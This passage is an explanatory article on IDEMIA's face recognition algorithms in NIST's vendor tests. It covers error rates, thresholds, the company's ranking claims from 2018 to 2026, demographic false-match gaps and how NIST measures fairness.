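# IDEMIA's facial recognition algorithms in NIST's tests: rankings, demographic differences and marketing

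## NIST's face recognition tests and IDEMIA's part in them

IDEMIA is a French company that sells face recognition, fingerprint and other identity technology to governments and businesses. Its biometrics business began in 1982 as Morpho Systèmes, a fingerprint identification firm, and later belonged to the aerospace group Safran, which called it Morpho and then Safran Identity & Security. In 2017 it merged with Oberthur Technologies, a maker of payment and SIM cards, and the merged company announced the name IDEMIA on 28 September. Police forces use its software in investigations, and border agencies use it to check travellers. According to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the group has more than 12,500 employees and two main divisions. IDEMIA Public Security sells biometric systems and counts 600 government agencies among its customers. IDEMIA Secure Transactions supplies banks, mobile operators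 and carmakers.

IDEMIA regularly enters its face recognition algorithms in tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and advertises the results. NIST has evaluated commercial and prototype face recognition since 2000, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). For most of that time the programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). Entry is free and open to developers anywhere in the world.

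The programme has two main tracks. One-to-one verification (1:1) compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person, as an airport gate does when it checks a traveller's face against a passport. One-to-many identification (1:N) searches a database of N people for the face in a photo. IDEMIA enters different algorithms in the two tracks.

### How NIST runs a test

To take part, a developer first signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). Under the agreement, nobody may enter anonymously, and NIST publishes the results under the developer's name. The developer then sends NIST its algorithm as an encrypted, pre-compiled software library. NIST staff can run the library but can't see how it works, so they call the evaluation a black-box test.

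NIST's work follows a fixed order of validation, timing, full evaluation, report generation and publication, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). Validation only confirms that the software produces the same outputs on NIST's computers as on the developer's. If the software is too slow or crashes, NIST stops and asks for a repaired version. The software may not contact any outside server or adapt to the photos it processes. NIST does not train it either, because customers almost always run face recognition software exactly as supplied.

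The photos come mostly from government files that developers do not hold. For the 1:N track, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes a main set of 26.6 million American police mugshots of 12.3 million people, and smaller sets of webcam pictures, side views and "wild" photos. The wild photos come from the internet instead, but developers do not know which ones NIST picked. NIST later added immigration photos: visa-style application portraits and pictures from airport immigration lanes and registered-traveller kiosks.

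Inside the library, the software finds the face in each photo and converts it, typically with a neural network, into a string of numbers that NIST calls a template. It then compares two templates and returns a similarity score. A higher score means a closer match, but each developer uses its own scale. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk to computer scientists, Grother (2026) listed the scores that four algorithms gave to two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An IDEMIA algorithm from 2024 returned 6803.72 and one from Paravision returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, so raw scores from different companies cannot be compared directly. NIST instead compares how often each algorithm errs once a threshold has been chosen for its scores.

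### The threshold and the two errors in 1:1 tests

That line is the threshold, and a pair of photos counts as a match only if its score is at or above it. The system's owner chooses the threshold, and the choice is a matter of policy because reducing one kind of mistake increases another.

To measure the mistakes in a 1:1 test, NIST runs many comparisons in which it already knows the answer. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of different people that the software wrongly declares matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. For a threshold *T*:

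FMR(*T*) = different-person pairs scoring *T* or more ÷ all different-person pairs

FNMR(*T*) = same-person pairs scoring below *T* ÷ all same-person pairs

In an invented example of the trade-off, an algorithm compares ten pairs of photos of the same person and returns the scores 95, 91, 88, 84, 80, 77, 71, 66, 58 and 49. It also compares ten pairs of photos of different people, which score 62, 54, 47, 41, 36, 30, 25, 19, 12 and 8. Only the threshold changes from one row of this table to the next.

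| Threshold | False matches | FMR | Misses | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 (62, 54, 47) | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 60 | 1 (62) | 10% | 2 (58, 49) | 20% |
| 70 | 0 | 0% | 3 (66, 58, 49) | 30% |

No threshold gets all twenty pairs right, because some strangers look more alike than two photos of the same person do. Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who administers the tests, explained in Route Fifty that a single percentage therefore cannot state an algorithm's accuracy. One has to give both rates, or fix one and report the other, and NIST usually does the latter. In the 1:1 results that Biometric Update covered in March 2026 (*Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*), the default FMR was one in a million, and the algorithms were compared by how few genuine pairs they rejected at that setting.

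When a phone or border gate fails to recognise its rightful user, the user is annoyed and tries again, whereas a false match lets an impostor through. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that nearly all working systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, a fact central to much of the later argument about IDEMIA. If an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers in one group than in another, the first group will suffer more false matches at the same threshold.

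### Searching a gallery

A 1:N search runs against a gallery, the database of enrolled faces. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return someone above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return them.

These rates differ from the 1:1 rates because a single search gives an algorithm millions of chances to be wrong. At an FMR of one in a million, which is strict for unlocking a phone, a search through 12 million faces would turn up about twelve wrong people on average. NIST calculated that, with a gallery of 26.1 million mugshots, an algorithm could make only about one false match in every 10 billion comparisons to keep false positives down to one search in 400. Both calculations hold only for software that compares the photo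 with every face one by one, which some software does not do.

Agencies use 1:N search in two different ways. In an investigation, a detective might submit a picture from a crime scene and ask for the 50 most similar faces in a mugshot database. The threshold is zero, so the software returns 50 candidates in order of similarity whether or not the right person is among them, and a human examiner goes through the list. The FPIR is therefore 100% by design and carries no information about the algorithm. NIST instead measures how often the right face is missing from first place or from the first 50. It does not test the examiner, although Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people's ability to do this job varies widely and that some do it badly.

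The other use relies on a high threshold. An agency that checks every new driving licence application for duplicates, or every arriving passenger against a list of deportees, doesn't have the staff to look through 50 faces each time. With the threshold set high, most searches should return nothing. NIST calls this "identification", and Grother also calls it "lights out" because the system can run without a person watching. A wrong hit in a search for visa fraud could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

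Grother illustrated the difference with a single search whose best candidates scored 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626, with weaker ones below. Under a rule to review up to eight candidates, a human looks at all of them. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the top candidate. If the person sought were the one at 2.998, an investigator could still spot the face, but the automatic system would miss it. The automatic system can miss even a face the algorithm ranks first, if its score is below the threshold.

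### Where a ranking comes from

NIST's results pages are long tables that readers can sort. An algorithm's rank depends on the error rate used for sorting, the set of photos, the setting and the date, and can change if any of these changes.

IDEMIA's ranking varied with the test conditions. One comparison in NIST's September 2019 report on 1:N search covered eight algorithms, including IDEMIA's idemia-5. On mugshots with no threshold, idemia-5 failed to put the right person first in 1.1% of searches, the highest miss rate of the eight. On "wild" (uncontrolled) photos, with the threshold set so that one search in 100 gave a false positive, it missed 34%, the third-lowest rate. It ranked higher on the wild photos despite missing far more because every algorithm in the comparison performed poorly on them.

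Later rankings also varied by category. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that IDEMIA, CloudWalk, SenseTime and NEC each led different categories in a later 1:N update. In the 1:1 results of March 2026, Biometric Update found that one algorithm from the American developer ROC ranked fourth on mugshots and fourteenth on a set that matched visa photos with turned faces. So there is no single NIST ranking, and a company that calls itself "number one at NIST" has left out the details needed to check the claim.

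The gaps between the top-ranked algorithms can also be very small. The lowest miss rate in the 2019 report was 0.038%, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches. With that many searches, a difference of 0.01 percentage points between two companies is about 15 misses.

The date of a ranking matters because NIST updates its tables often. The June 2019 edition of the 1:1 report was the sixteenth in two years. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) added nine algorithms, with results for another 23 due within two weeks. It listed only two algorithms per developer and retired older ones as new ones came in. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in their answers to developers that an old algorithm can therefore drop off the main page even if it outperforms its replacement.

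### Prototypes, schedules and names

The algorithms in these tables are prototypes from research laboratories. Under the 2021 agreement, a submission need not be in use or on sale, but it must be stable and follow the test plan. The version of IDEMIA's algorithm that did well at NIST may therefore not be the one in the product a customer buys, and a police force with an older contract may be running an algorithm several generations behind. NIST also requires developers who publicise their results to add that these "do not constitute an endorsement" of any product or company. In his 2026 talk, Grother labelled the benchmarks as neither certification nor procurement.

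Developers may send one algorithm to each of the two tracks every four calendar months. Grother and colleagues say this limit saves computing time and slows developers who would otherwise tune their software to the test through repeated attempts. When NIST restarted the 1:N track in February 2018, however, it invited each developer to send up to seven prototypes. Since 2019, developers have had to show high accuracy in the 1:1 track before they can enter the 1:N track.

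NIST split FRVT in two in July 2023, a date given by the developer Neurotechnology. Tests of who is in a picture became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Tests that analyse a picture in other ways, such as estimating age or detecting a doctored image, became the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE). The rules for taking part did not change, according to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated). IDEMIA's press release of August 2026 uses both names, announcing an FRTE result at the top and mentioning the company's "FRVT" rankings in the company description at the bottom.

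The names of 1:1 and 1:N algorithms are easy to confuse. For the 1:1 track, NIST tells developers to use the company's name and a three-digit number that starts at 000 and rises by one with each library they send. In the 1:N track, the algorithms of 2018 had a single digit. So idemia_004 is a 1:1 algorithm and idemia_4 is a different, 1:N algorithm, and results for one do not apply to the other. The 1:N track later moved to three digits as well. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) plots idemia_4 and idemia_007 on the same 1:N chart. For three-digit names, a reader therefore has to check which track's report the name comes from.

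## Accuracy rankings and how IDEMIA advertised them, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, IDEMIA announced at least five first places for accuracy in NIST's face recognition tests. It also made two looser claims to be ahead, in 2019 and 2025. IDEMIA usually gave only some of the details needed to check its claims.

| Date | Track | Photos | Field | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 1:1 | Selfies; webcam pictures | 33 competitors | First in both |
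| March 2019 | 1:N | Portraits; "wild" photos | Suppliers to US agencies | 30% better |
| March 2021 | 1:N | Border photos, gallery of 1.6 million | 75 systems | First, 99.65% correct |
| August 2021 | 1:N | Border photos, gallery of 1.6 million | Over 75 systems | First, 99.5% correct |
| February 2023 | 1:N | Gallery of 12 million | 114 systems | First, 99.88% correct |
| June 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | "Leads" in accuracy |
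| August 2026 | 1:N | All mugshot types; visa-border photos | Not specified | First in both |

### 2018 and 2019

In 2018, IDEMIA announced that its algorithm was the most accurate of 33 in NIST's 1:1 test on selfies and on webcam pictures, according to Biometric Update's *IDEMIA claims top spot in two categories*. It also said that its MorphoFACE product and ONELook airport gates used the same core technology. The 1:1 test did not measure how well IDEMIA could search a police database, which is a 1:N task.

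In March 2019, IDEMIA announced that in 1:N search it had outperformed "other similar providers" to US government agencies by 30%, both on controlled portraits and on wild photos. It said NIST had tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers, but the 30% compared IDEMIA only with companies that supply US agencies, which it did not name. IDEMIA also did not explain what the 30% measured. It most likely meant 30% fewer misses, for example seven missed people in 1,000 searches where a rival missed ten.

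Other developers ranked ahead of IDEMIA in the full field. Biometric Update's *NEC tops several NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test categories* reported that NEC, a Japanese technology company, came first on NIST's main 2018 photo set, with and without a threshold. In NIST's comparison of eight algorithms that September, idemia-5 had the highest miss rate on mugshots, though it did much better on wild photos. IDEMIA may have based its 30% figure on another version, and the figure may be right for the suppliers it had in mind, but a buyer could not check it without knowing their names.

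The same release described IDEMIA's algorithm as one of the top performers "with various demographic groups" in NIST's latest test, but gave no figures. NIST had left demographics out of its 1:N report of November 2018 and promised a separate report on them, so the ranking must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the 1:1 track.

Algorithms in NIST's tables are prototypes, which is a real concern for buyers. IDEMIA said in the announcement that customers could already get the improved algorithm in the latest release of its matching system.

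### First place in 2021

IDEMIA's first place in the 1:N update of 26 March 2021 is easier to check because the trade press printed the error rates. Perala (2021) reported in *IDEMIA Tops 1:N Accuracy Ranking in Latest FRVT Evaluation* that IDEMIA missed 0.16% of mugshot searches and 0.35% of visa-border searches, each against a gallery of 1.6 million. A visa-border search compares a picture from an airport immigration lane with a gallery of visa-style portraits. NIST set the threshold to allow an FPIR of 0.003, or three false positives per 1,000 searches. Biometric Update's *Idemia's facial recognition ranks first on NIST's new 1:N leaderboard* reported 75 tested systems and 281 entries.

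Three weeks earlier, in their report of 4 March, Grother and colleagues had named the Chinese developer SenseTime and NEC as the most accurate on a gallery of 12 million mugshots at a strict threshold. IDEMIA's idemia_007 ranked roughly 20th of about 50 algorithms on a chart ordered by miss rate. IDEMIA almost certainly rose because it submitted a new algorithm.

The March report also explains why rankings depend so much on the threshold. At one false positive per 1,000 searches, SenseTime and NEC missed between 3% and 5% of the people they should have found, and every other algorithm on the chart missed more than 8%. The two leaders' miss rates stayed fairly flat until the threshold allowed only about one false positive in 400 searches, then rose quickly. The leaderboard setting of three in 1,000 is just short of that rise. To reduce false positives further, the threshold has to exclude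 matches between lookalikes, twins and records of one person held under two identities, and some of these pairs score higher than two photos of the same person taken years apart.

In August 2021 IDEMIA's US unit, IDEMIA National Security Solutions, announced that the company still held first place. Biometric Update's *Idemia's facial recognition accuracy confirmed as solution maintains top ranking* (2021) gave its accuracy as 99.5% on visa-border photos, at an FPIR of 0.1%. The March figure was higher, at 99.65%, but NIST had then allowed three false positives per 1,000 searches rather than one. IDEMIA missed 3.5 enrolled people per 1,000 searches in March and five in August. The August announcement was the company's most informative, since it stated the photo set, the gallery size and both error rates.

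By January 2022 NEC was advertising first place on the 12-million mugshot gallery and in two tests with old photos.

### What "99.88% out of 12 million" means

In February 2023 IDEMIA announced that it had ranked first of 114 systems tested in the 1:N track, with "99.88% correct matches out of 12 million face images". Biometric Update reported that IDEMIA had correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces. Taken literally, that would mean 11,985,600 correct matches and 14,400 failures.

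Twelve million is the number of people in the gallery NIST searched each photo against, not the number of people it searched for. When the person was in the gallery, the software returned the right match in 99.88% of searches. The remaining 0.12% is the false negative identification rate (FNIR), about 1.2 misses per 1,000 searches. If NIST ran as many of these searches as the 154,549 in its 2019 report, IDEMIA's software missed about 185 people. The result is still remarkable, because each success meant picking one person out of 12 million.

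The percentage does not account for false positives. IDEMIA did not state the FPIR, but NIST's leaderboards used 0.003 in 2021 and 2024. If the same setting applied in 2023, about three in every 1,000 searches for someone not in the gallery would have returned a false match.

IDEMIA's first place covered one category of eight, the search of the largest gallery. Biometric Update listed the Chinese developer CloudWalk as the leader in four: side-view mugshots, visa-border photos, kiosk photos and border photos at least ten years old. SenseTime led another mugshot search and the webcam search, and NEC led on mugshots at least 12 years old.

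The 114 "systems" in IDEMIA's comparison were probably developers, each counted once, because NIST had by then evaluated more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers.

### How the lead changed hands

The 12-million mugshot search is the category that IDEMIA and NEC have both advertised most prominently. Their announcements, together with trade reports, give this sequence of leaders:

| Date | Leader | Miss rate |
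|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | NEC | Not stated |
| February 2023 | IDEMIA | 0.12% |
| Early 2024 | NEC | 0.12% |
| April 2025 | NEC | 0.07% |
| March 2026 | NEC | 0.06% |
| August 2026 | IDEMIA | Not stated |

SEN News' *NEC Aces NIST 1N Test* (2024) gives NEC's winning score in early 2024 as 99.88%, the figure IDEMIA had advertised a year before. Biometric Update reported that NEC led half the categories in that update and that CloudWalk and SenseTime shared the others, which left IDEMIA without a first place.

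Such changes can depend on very few photos. At an FPIR of 0.001, SenseTime missed 0.10% of searches, Innovatrics 0.11%, IDEMIA 0.12% and NEC 0.15%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In a test the size of NIST's 2019 one, only about 15 misses would separate SenseTime from Innovatrics, or Innovatrics from IDEMIA, and chance would typically move each company's count by a dozen or so. Using the same photos for every algorithm cancels out some of that chance variation, but a one-place difference at this level is still weak evidence that one product is better. Grother and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors on good portraits to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality, so the leaders are competing over a small number of difficult photos.

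IDEMIA kept advertising through this period. In November 2024, IDEMIA Public Security (2024) published a release with "Top-Ranking Accuracy" in the title. The release listed first places for fingerprint matching, age estimation and fairness in face recognition, but no placing for face recognition accuracy.

In June 2025 Vincent Bouatou, the division's chief technology officer, wrote that it "leads in facial recognition matching accuracy". Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots* quoted him, but its summary of the 1:N results put IDEMIA in the top ten across mugshot and visa photos. Two months earlier, NEC (2025) had announced that it ranked first on the 12-million gallery and in the top two in all eight categories. Bouatou also said that IDEMIA's 1:N algorithm had the highest accuracy score in the 2024 test. The figures from early 2024 and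 July 2024 do not support this, although he may have meant a later update.

Rivals also choose their comparisons. The American developer ROC advertised number-one rankings in March 2025, and one of them included only Western providers, according to Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy*. That leaves out NEC, SenseTime and CloudWalk.

### August 2026 and after

NEC (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had ranked first again, with an error rate of 0.06% on the 12-million gallery. It also claimed first place in two searches of 1.6 million images and in a test of ageing.

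On 13 August IDEMIA Public Security announced that it had overtaken all its competitors in "most of the tested scenarios". It claimed first place in visa-border search and in all types of mugshot search, including the 12-million gallery, a much broader claim than the single category of 2023. It also claimed a "top tier" place for fairness. But it gave no error rates, no threshold and no number of competitors. The only accuracy figure was that visa-border errors had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, which could mean a drop from 0.5% to 0.3% or from 0.2% to 0.12%. If NEC's March algorithm was still in the table and NIST had not changed the test, NEC's result implies that IDEMIA missed no more than about six people in 10,000 in mugshot searches.

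Three days earlier, Singal (2026) had written in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the accuracy gaps were narrowing and that developers were now also competing on scalability and side-view matching.

The table changed again in September. In *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, Singal (2026) wrote that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, "storms the 1:N leaderboard". TrueSight had already made a strong debut in the 1:1 track. It is unclear how many first places IDEMIA kept, because TrueSight could have ranked high in several categories without winning the ones IDEMIA had led. IDEMIA's claim is based on a result from August 2026, so a buyer who sees it in later advertising should check it against NIST's current table.

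IDEMIA has placed less prominently in the 1:1 track in recent years. In September 2022 its idemia_009 algorithm ranked between fourth and ninth in five categories, and the company advertised the algorithm's fairness instead, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. The six developers that Biometric Update named among the most accurate in March 2026 did not include IDEMIA. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leaders in that track were shifting again by 21 September.

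In October NIST set a new 1:1 accuracy threshold that newcomers must meet before entering the 1:N track, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). If this keeps weak newcomers out, beating a given number of rivals will be slightly better evidence of accuracy than it was before.

### NIST's name and the value of its tests

IDEMIA's North American business describes the company at the foot of the August 2026 release as "recognized by" NIST "as a top-ranking participant" in the FRVT rankings and in a simulation of airport passenger processing. It adds that this reinforces the "trustworthiness and reliability" of its products. IDEMIA has ranked at or near the top of NIST's tables many times. But "recognized" suggests an award, and NIST's benchmarks are neither an award nor a certification.

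NIST wrote in its September 2019 and March 2021 reports that identifying a product or company does not imply recommendation or endorsement, or that the product is "necessarily the best available for the purpose". NIST asks developers to print a similar disclaimer. Innovatrics printed it beneath a chart of July 2025 results, but the August 2026 release on IDEMIA's North American site has none.

Buyers still have good reasons to care about the rankings. Few police forces or border agencies could assemble millions of photos with known identities and run a hundred companies' software on them. NIST does this for them and publishes the poor results along with the good ones. It also withholds the photos from developers, which Grother and colleagues point out resembles normal use, since developers often have no access to their customers' pictures. IDEMIA made a similar case for the tests in 2021,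 when Jean-Christophe Fondeur, then its chief technology officer, said it was important for government agencies to compare algorithms on large volumes of data.

The tests are also far better at separating good software from bad than first place from third. In the March 2021 report, miss rates for a single task ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%. Miss rates could differ tenfold between versions from the same company, and faster software was sometimes much less accurate. One NEC algorithm prepared templates much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people.

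The type of photo mattered just as much. Even the more accurate algorithms often missed over 20% of people in kiosk photos, where the camera had cut off part of the face or the traveller was looking down. A border agency that uses such kiosks would learn more from the table's kiosk results than from a first-place ranking on mugshots.

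## One-to-one tests: higher false match rates for Black women, and IDEMIA's reply

NIST's accuracy rankings pool everyone in a photo set, so an algorithm can rank well overall and still make far more errors on some groups than others. Two of IDEMIA's 1:1 algorithms had such a gap in July 2019, according to Wired's *The Best Algorithms Still Struggle to Recognize Black Faces* (2019). Both were more likely to confuse two different Black women than two white women, two Black men or two white men.

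At the threshold where the algorithms falsely matched different white women once in 10,000 comparisons, they falsely matched different Black women about once in 1,000, or about ten times as often. Evaluators often use a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000.

NIST's July report covered software from more than 50 companies, and Wired found gaps similar to IDEMIA's among many of the top performers. NIST found that white men usually had the lowest false match rate and Black women the highest.

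The FMR counts only comparisons of different people, so at a passport gate the rate of 100 per 100,000 for Black women would apply only to those using someone else's passport. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 carries the passport of someone else of the same race and sex. Among 10 million Black women there would be 1,000 impostors, and the software would let about one of them through. Among 10 million white women, the expected number of impostors let through would be 0.1. Few people would be affected in either case, but a Black woman whose passport was stolen would be ten times as likely to be successfully impersonated as a white woman whose passport was stolen.

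Wired introduced the result with examples of IDEMIA's police customers and an FBI system that searches 30 million mugshots. Those searches are one-to-many (1:N), but the July result came from one-to-one (1:1) tests, so it doesn't show that those searches have the same tenfold gap. NIST later detected no such gap in IDEMIA's 1:N software.

### What IDEMIA said

Donnie Scott, who led IDEMIA's public security division in the United States, replied in Wired that the company had not released the tested algorithms commercially and that it checked for demographic differences while developing its products. He thought the gap probably came from engineers pushing for the best overall accuracy on NIST's closely watched tests. "There are physical differences in people," he said, and algorithms would improve on different people at different rates.

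NIST says that submissions may be prototypes, which fits Scott's first point. The two IDEMIA algorithms in the July report were idemia-003, from October 2018, and idemia-004, from March 2019. In March 2019, however, IDEMIA was also advertising good results across demographic groups and telling customers that they could already get its improved algorithm. That announcement concerned 1:N search, so it does not contradict Scott. Still, a company that uses its prototypes' accuracy to sell products cannot easily dismiss the same prototypes' errors as irrelevant to those products.

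Such gaps appeared in commercial systems, not just prototypes. Wired also reported that the Department of Homeland Security tested 11 identity-checking systems, which generally took longer to process people with darker skin and identified them less accurately, though some vendors did better than others.

Outsiders cannot verify the checks that Scott described, and Wired gave no figures from them. But IDEMIA could also have learned about the gap from NIST. Grother and colleagues wrote that NIST had been giving developers of 1:1 algorithms data on demographic differences since 2017, hoping the developers would fix those differences.

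NIST partly supports Scott's explanation for the gap. Grother and colleagues wrote that "a prime incentive" for developers in its tests was to reduce misses across the board. A developer gained little in the rankings by evening out false matches between groups. NIST said it would start reporting results in a way that encouraged developers to make false positive rates roughly equal.

IDEMIA's own accuracy results fit the explanation less well. On mugshots, the category that Grother and colleagues marked most important, idemia-003 ranked 65th and idemia-004 ranked 68th among 131 algorithms. They missed 1.88% and 1.99% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in 100,000, while the leader, from VisionLabs, missed 0.36%. If IDEMIA's engineers had given up evenness across groups for accuracy, they seem to have gained little accuracy on mugshots. They improved more on "wild" photos, where misses fell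 from 5.8% to 3.1% between the two versions and IDEMIA rose from 77th to 27th.

Also, the incentive explains why a developer might leave a gap alone, but not why the gap existed.

### NIST's larger study

In December 2019 Grother and colleagues published NISTIR 8280, a much larger study of demographic differences. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections:

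- mugshots taken in the United States
- portraits of people applying for immigration benefits
- visa photos
- pictures of travellers at the border

The first three were mostly of good quality. The border pictures were worse because officers took them with little time and in poor conditions.

Only the mugshots included a record of race. For the other collections, NIST used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. Country of birth is a less precise guide to race, but it is directly relevant to software that checks travellers.

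False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, whereas miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the 1:1 tests on application portraits, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. On American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. Most algorithms falsely matched women two to five times as often as men. Children and old people also had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

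These results weaken Scott's remark about physical differences. Several algorithms developed in China gave low FMRs for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. If physical differences were the whole cause, algorithms from every country should have had high FMRs for the same groups. Grother and colleagues suggested that the developer's location may reflect the kinds of faces in its training data. They did not test this, or try to relate errors to skin tone or find any other technical cause. They also did not test the effect of makeup, which Wired mentioned as a partial explanation for worse results on women.

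Misses followed a different pattern. On mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates, though Grother and colleagues warned that this might reflect shorter intervals between their photos. On the lower-quality border pictures, misses were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The researchers attributed the difference to image quality. Mugshots follow a photographic standard designed to work for both dark and light skin, and border pictures often fall short of it.

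A group can have both few missed matches and many false ones. If an algorithm gives high similarity scores to every pair of photos of Black women, it will recognise the same woman more reliably but also confuse different women more often. Grother and colleagues cite a Florida Institute of Technology study of four algorithms that found this combination in mugshots of African Americans.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *The Critics Were Wrong*, a well-known defence of the industry, that NIST's most accurate algorithms showed no significant demographic bias. Its example for 1:1 tests was 17 leading algorithms that missed at most 0.49% of Black women and at most 0.85% of white men. Those are miss rates, so they do not rebut a complaint about false matches. ITIF's point that algorithms differ greatly in quality is better supported.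 Grother and colleagues also expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps because they make fewer errors. But Wired reported that many of the top performers had a gap like IDEMIA's.

### Reading the charts for a single algorithm

NIST published more than 1,200 pages of charts with the study because an agency usually buys one algorithm, and averages across the field are of little use to it. The annex for 1:1 tests on mugshots is NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). Each algorithm has a page with a curve for each race and sex, plotting misses against false matches. Symbols on the curves mark the same threshold for every group, so a reader can see how much error rates differ between groups at that threshold.

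NIST calibrated these charts on white men, marking the thresholds at which their false match rate was one in 100,000, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Wired's tenfold figure instead compares Black women with white women. If an algorithm falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white women, and white women three times as often as white men, it would falsely match Black women thirty times as often as white men. Readers therefore need to convert to a common baseline before comparing Wired's figure with an annex chart.

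Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. NIST ran about three million different-person comparisons for each group, always pairing people of the same race and sex. An FMR of one in 10,000 would produce about 300 false matches, and one in 1,000 would produce about 3,000. The number of same-person comparisons used to calculate miss rates varied more between groups, from nearly two million for Black men to only 10,995 for Asian women. A miss rate of 0.5% among Asian women would therefore come from about 55 failed comparisons.

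### Why not raise the threshold?

A border agency worried about the gap could raise its threshold until the FMR for Black women fell to one in 10,000. Grother and colleagues list higher thresholds among the possible remedies, along with more diverse training data and combining iris recognition with face recognition. Nearly all systems apply one threshold to everybody, so the change would affect all groups. Even if the tenfold ratio held, Black women would be much better protected, because 100,000 comparisons in each group would give about 10 false matches of Black women instead of 100, and about one of white women instead of 10.

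A higher threshold also rejects more genuine pairs, so misses increase in every group. IDEMIA's results on visa photos in the July 2019 report by Grother and colleagues give some idea of how much. "Matched" pairs in this table are different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

| Threshold set to give | idemia-003 misses | idemia-004 misses |
|---|---|---|
| FMR of 1 in 10,000, random pairs | 0.82% | 0.65% |
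| FMR of 1 in 10,000, matched pairs | 2.22% | 1.60% |
| FMR of 1 in 1,000,000, random pairs | 3.16% | 2.44% |

People who share a sex, an age group and a country of birth look more alike than people picked at random. Their FMR at a given threshold is at least ten times higher, so bringing it back down to one in 10,000 requires a stricter threshold. For idemia-004, this raised misses from 65 to 160 in every 10,000 genuine pairs. These figures cover all the visa photos, so the increase for Black or white women alone could be larger or smaller.

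A separate threshold for each group would avoid this drawback for the other groups, but the system would have to sort people by race and sex before checking them. Grother and colleagues considered tailoring thresholds to individual users but advised against it. They also pointed out that nobody had ever formally specified how large a demographic gap a biometric system may have. There is therefore no official standard for judging a tenfold gap or a smaller one.

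### IDEMIA's fairness claim of 2022

In September 2022 IDEMIA announced that its idemia-009 algorithm ranked first for "fairness", or evenness of false match rates (FMR), among the 100 most accurate algorithms in the 1:1 track. Biometric Update reported that IDEMIA also claimed the algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors, as of NIST's report of 30 August. Fondeur, the chief technology officer, spoke of a "battle for fairness".

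Limiting the comparison to accurate algorithms was reasonable, because software that gave out random scores would falsely match every group at the same rate but be useless. IDEMIA also had idemia-009's high accuracy rankings to support its claim. Taken at face value, the announcement describes a large change from the 2019 algorithms.

The ranking did not support some of the wording. HSToday, a homeland security news site, carried IDEMIA's statement that its FMR "hardly differs" between groups and that the algorithm "identifies all subjects equally well". An even FMR supports only the first claim. To identify everyone equally well, an algorithm must also fail to recognize people equally often in each group, which NIST measures separately. "Twice as fair" is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how one combines dozens of error rates into a single number, and Biometric Update's account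 did not name the measure.

NIST itself was unsure which statistic to use to measure bias. On 12 July, seven weeks before the report IDEMIA cited, it published a draft on the problem, NIST IR 8429. Much of the draft explained the competing statistics, and NIST asked readers to suggest improvements. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, bias had fallen as developers worked on it, but the size of the drop was hard to measure.

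### How NIST sums up the gaps

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* web page, which has a summary table last updated on 5 March 2025, explains how NIST measures false matches. NIST compares good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with each algorithm's threshold set to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or three in 100,000. It then calculates the FMR for each of 50 groups, which combine five regions, five age groups and two sexes. The table gives the best and worst of these rates and several ways of comparing them.

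The simplest measure divides the worst rate by the best. Another divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* groups' rates. An invented example with four groups shows how much the choice matters. Algorithm A has false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 10 per 100,000, and algorithm B has 1, 10, 10 and 10.

| Measure | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
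| Worst ÷ best | 10 | 10 |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 5.6 | 1.8 |
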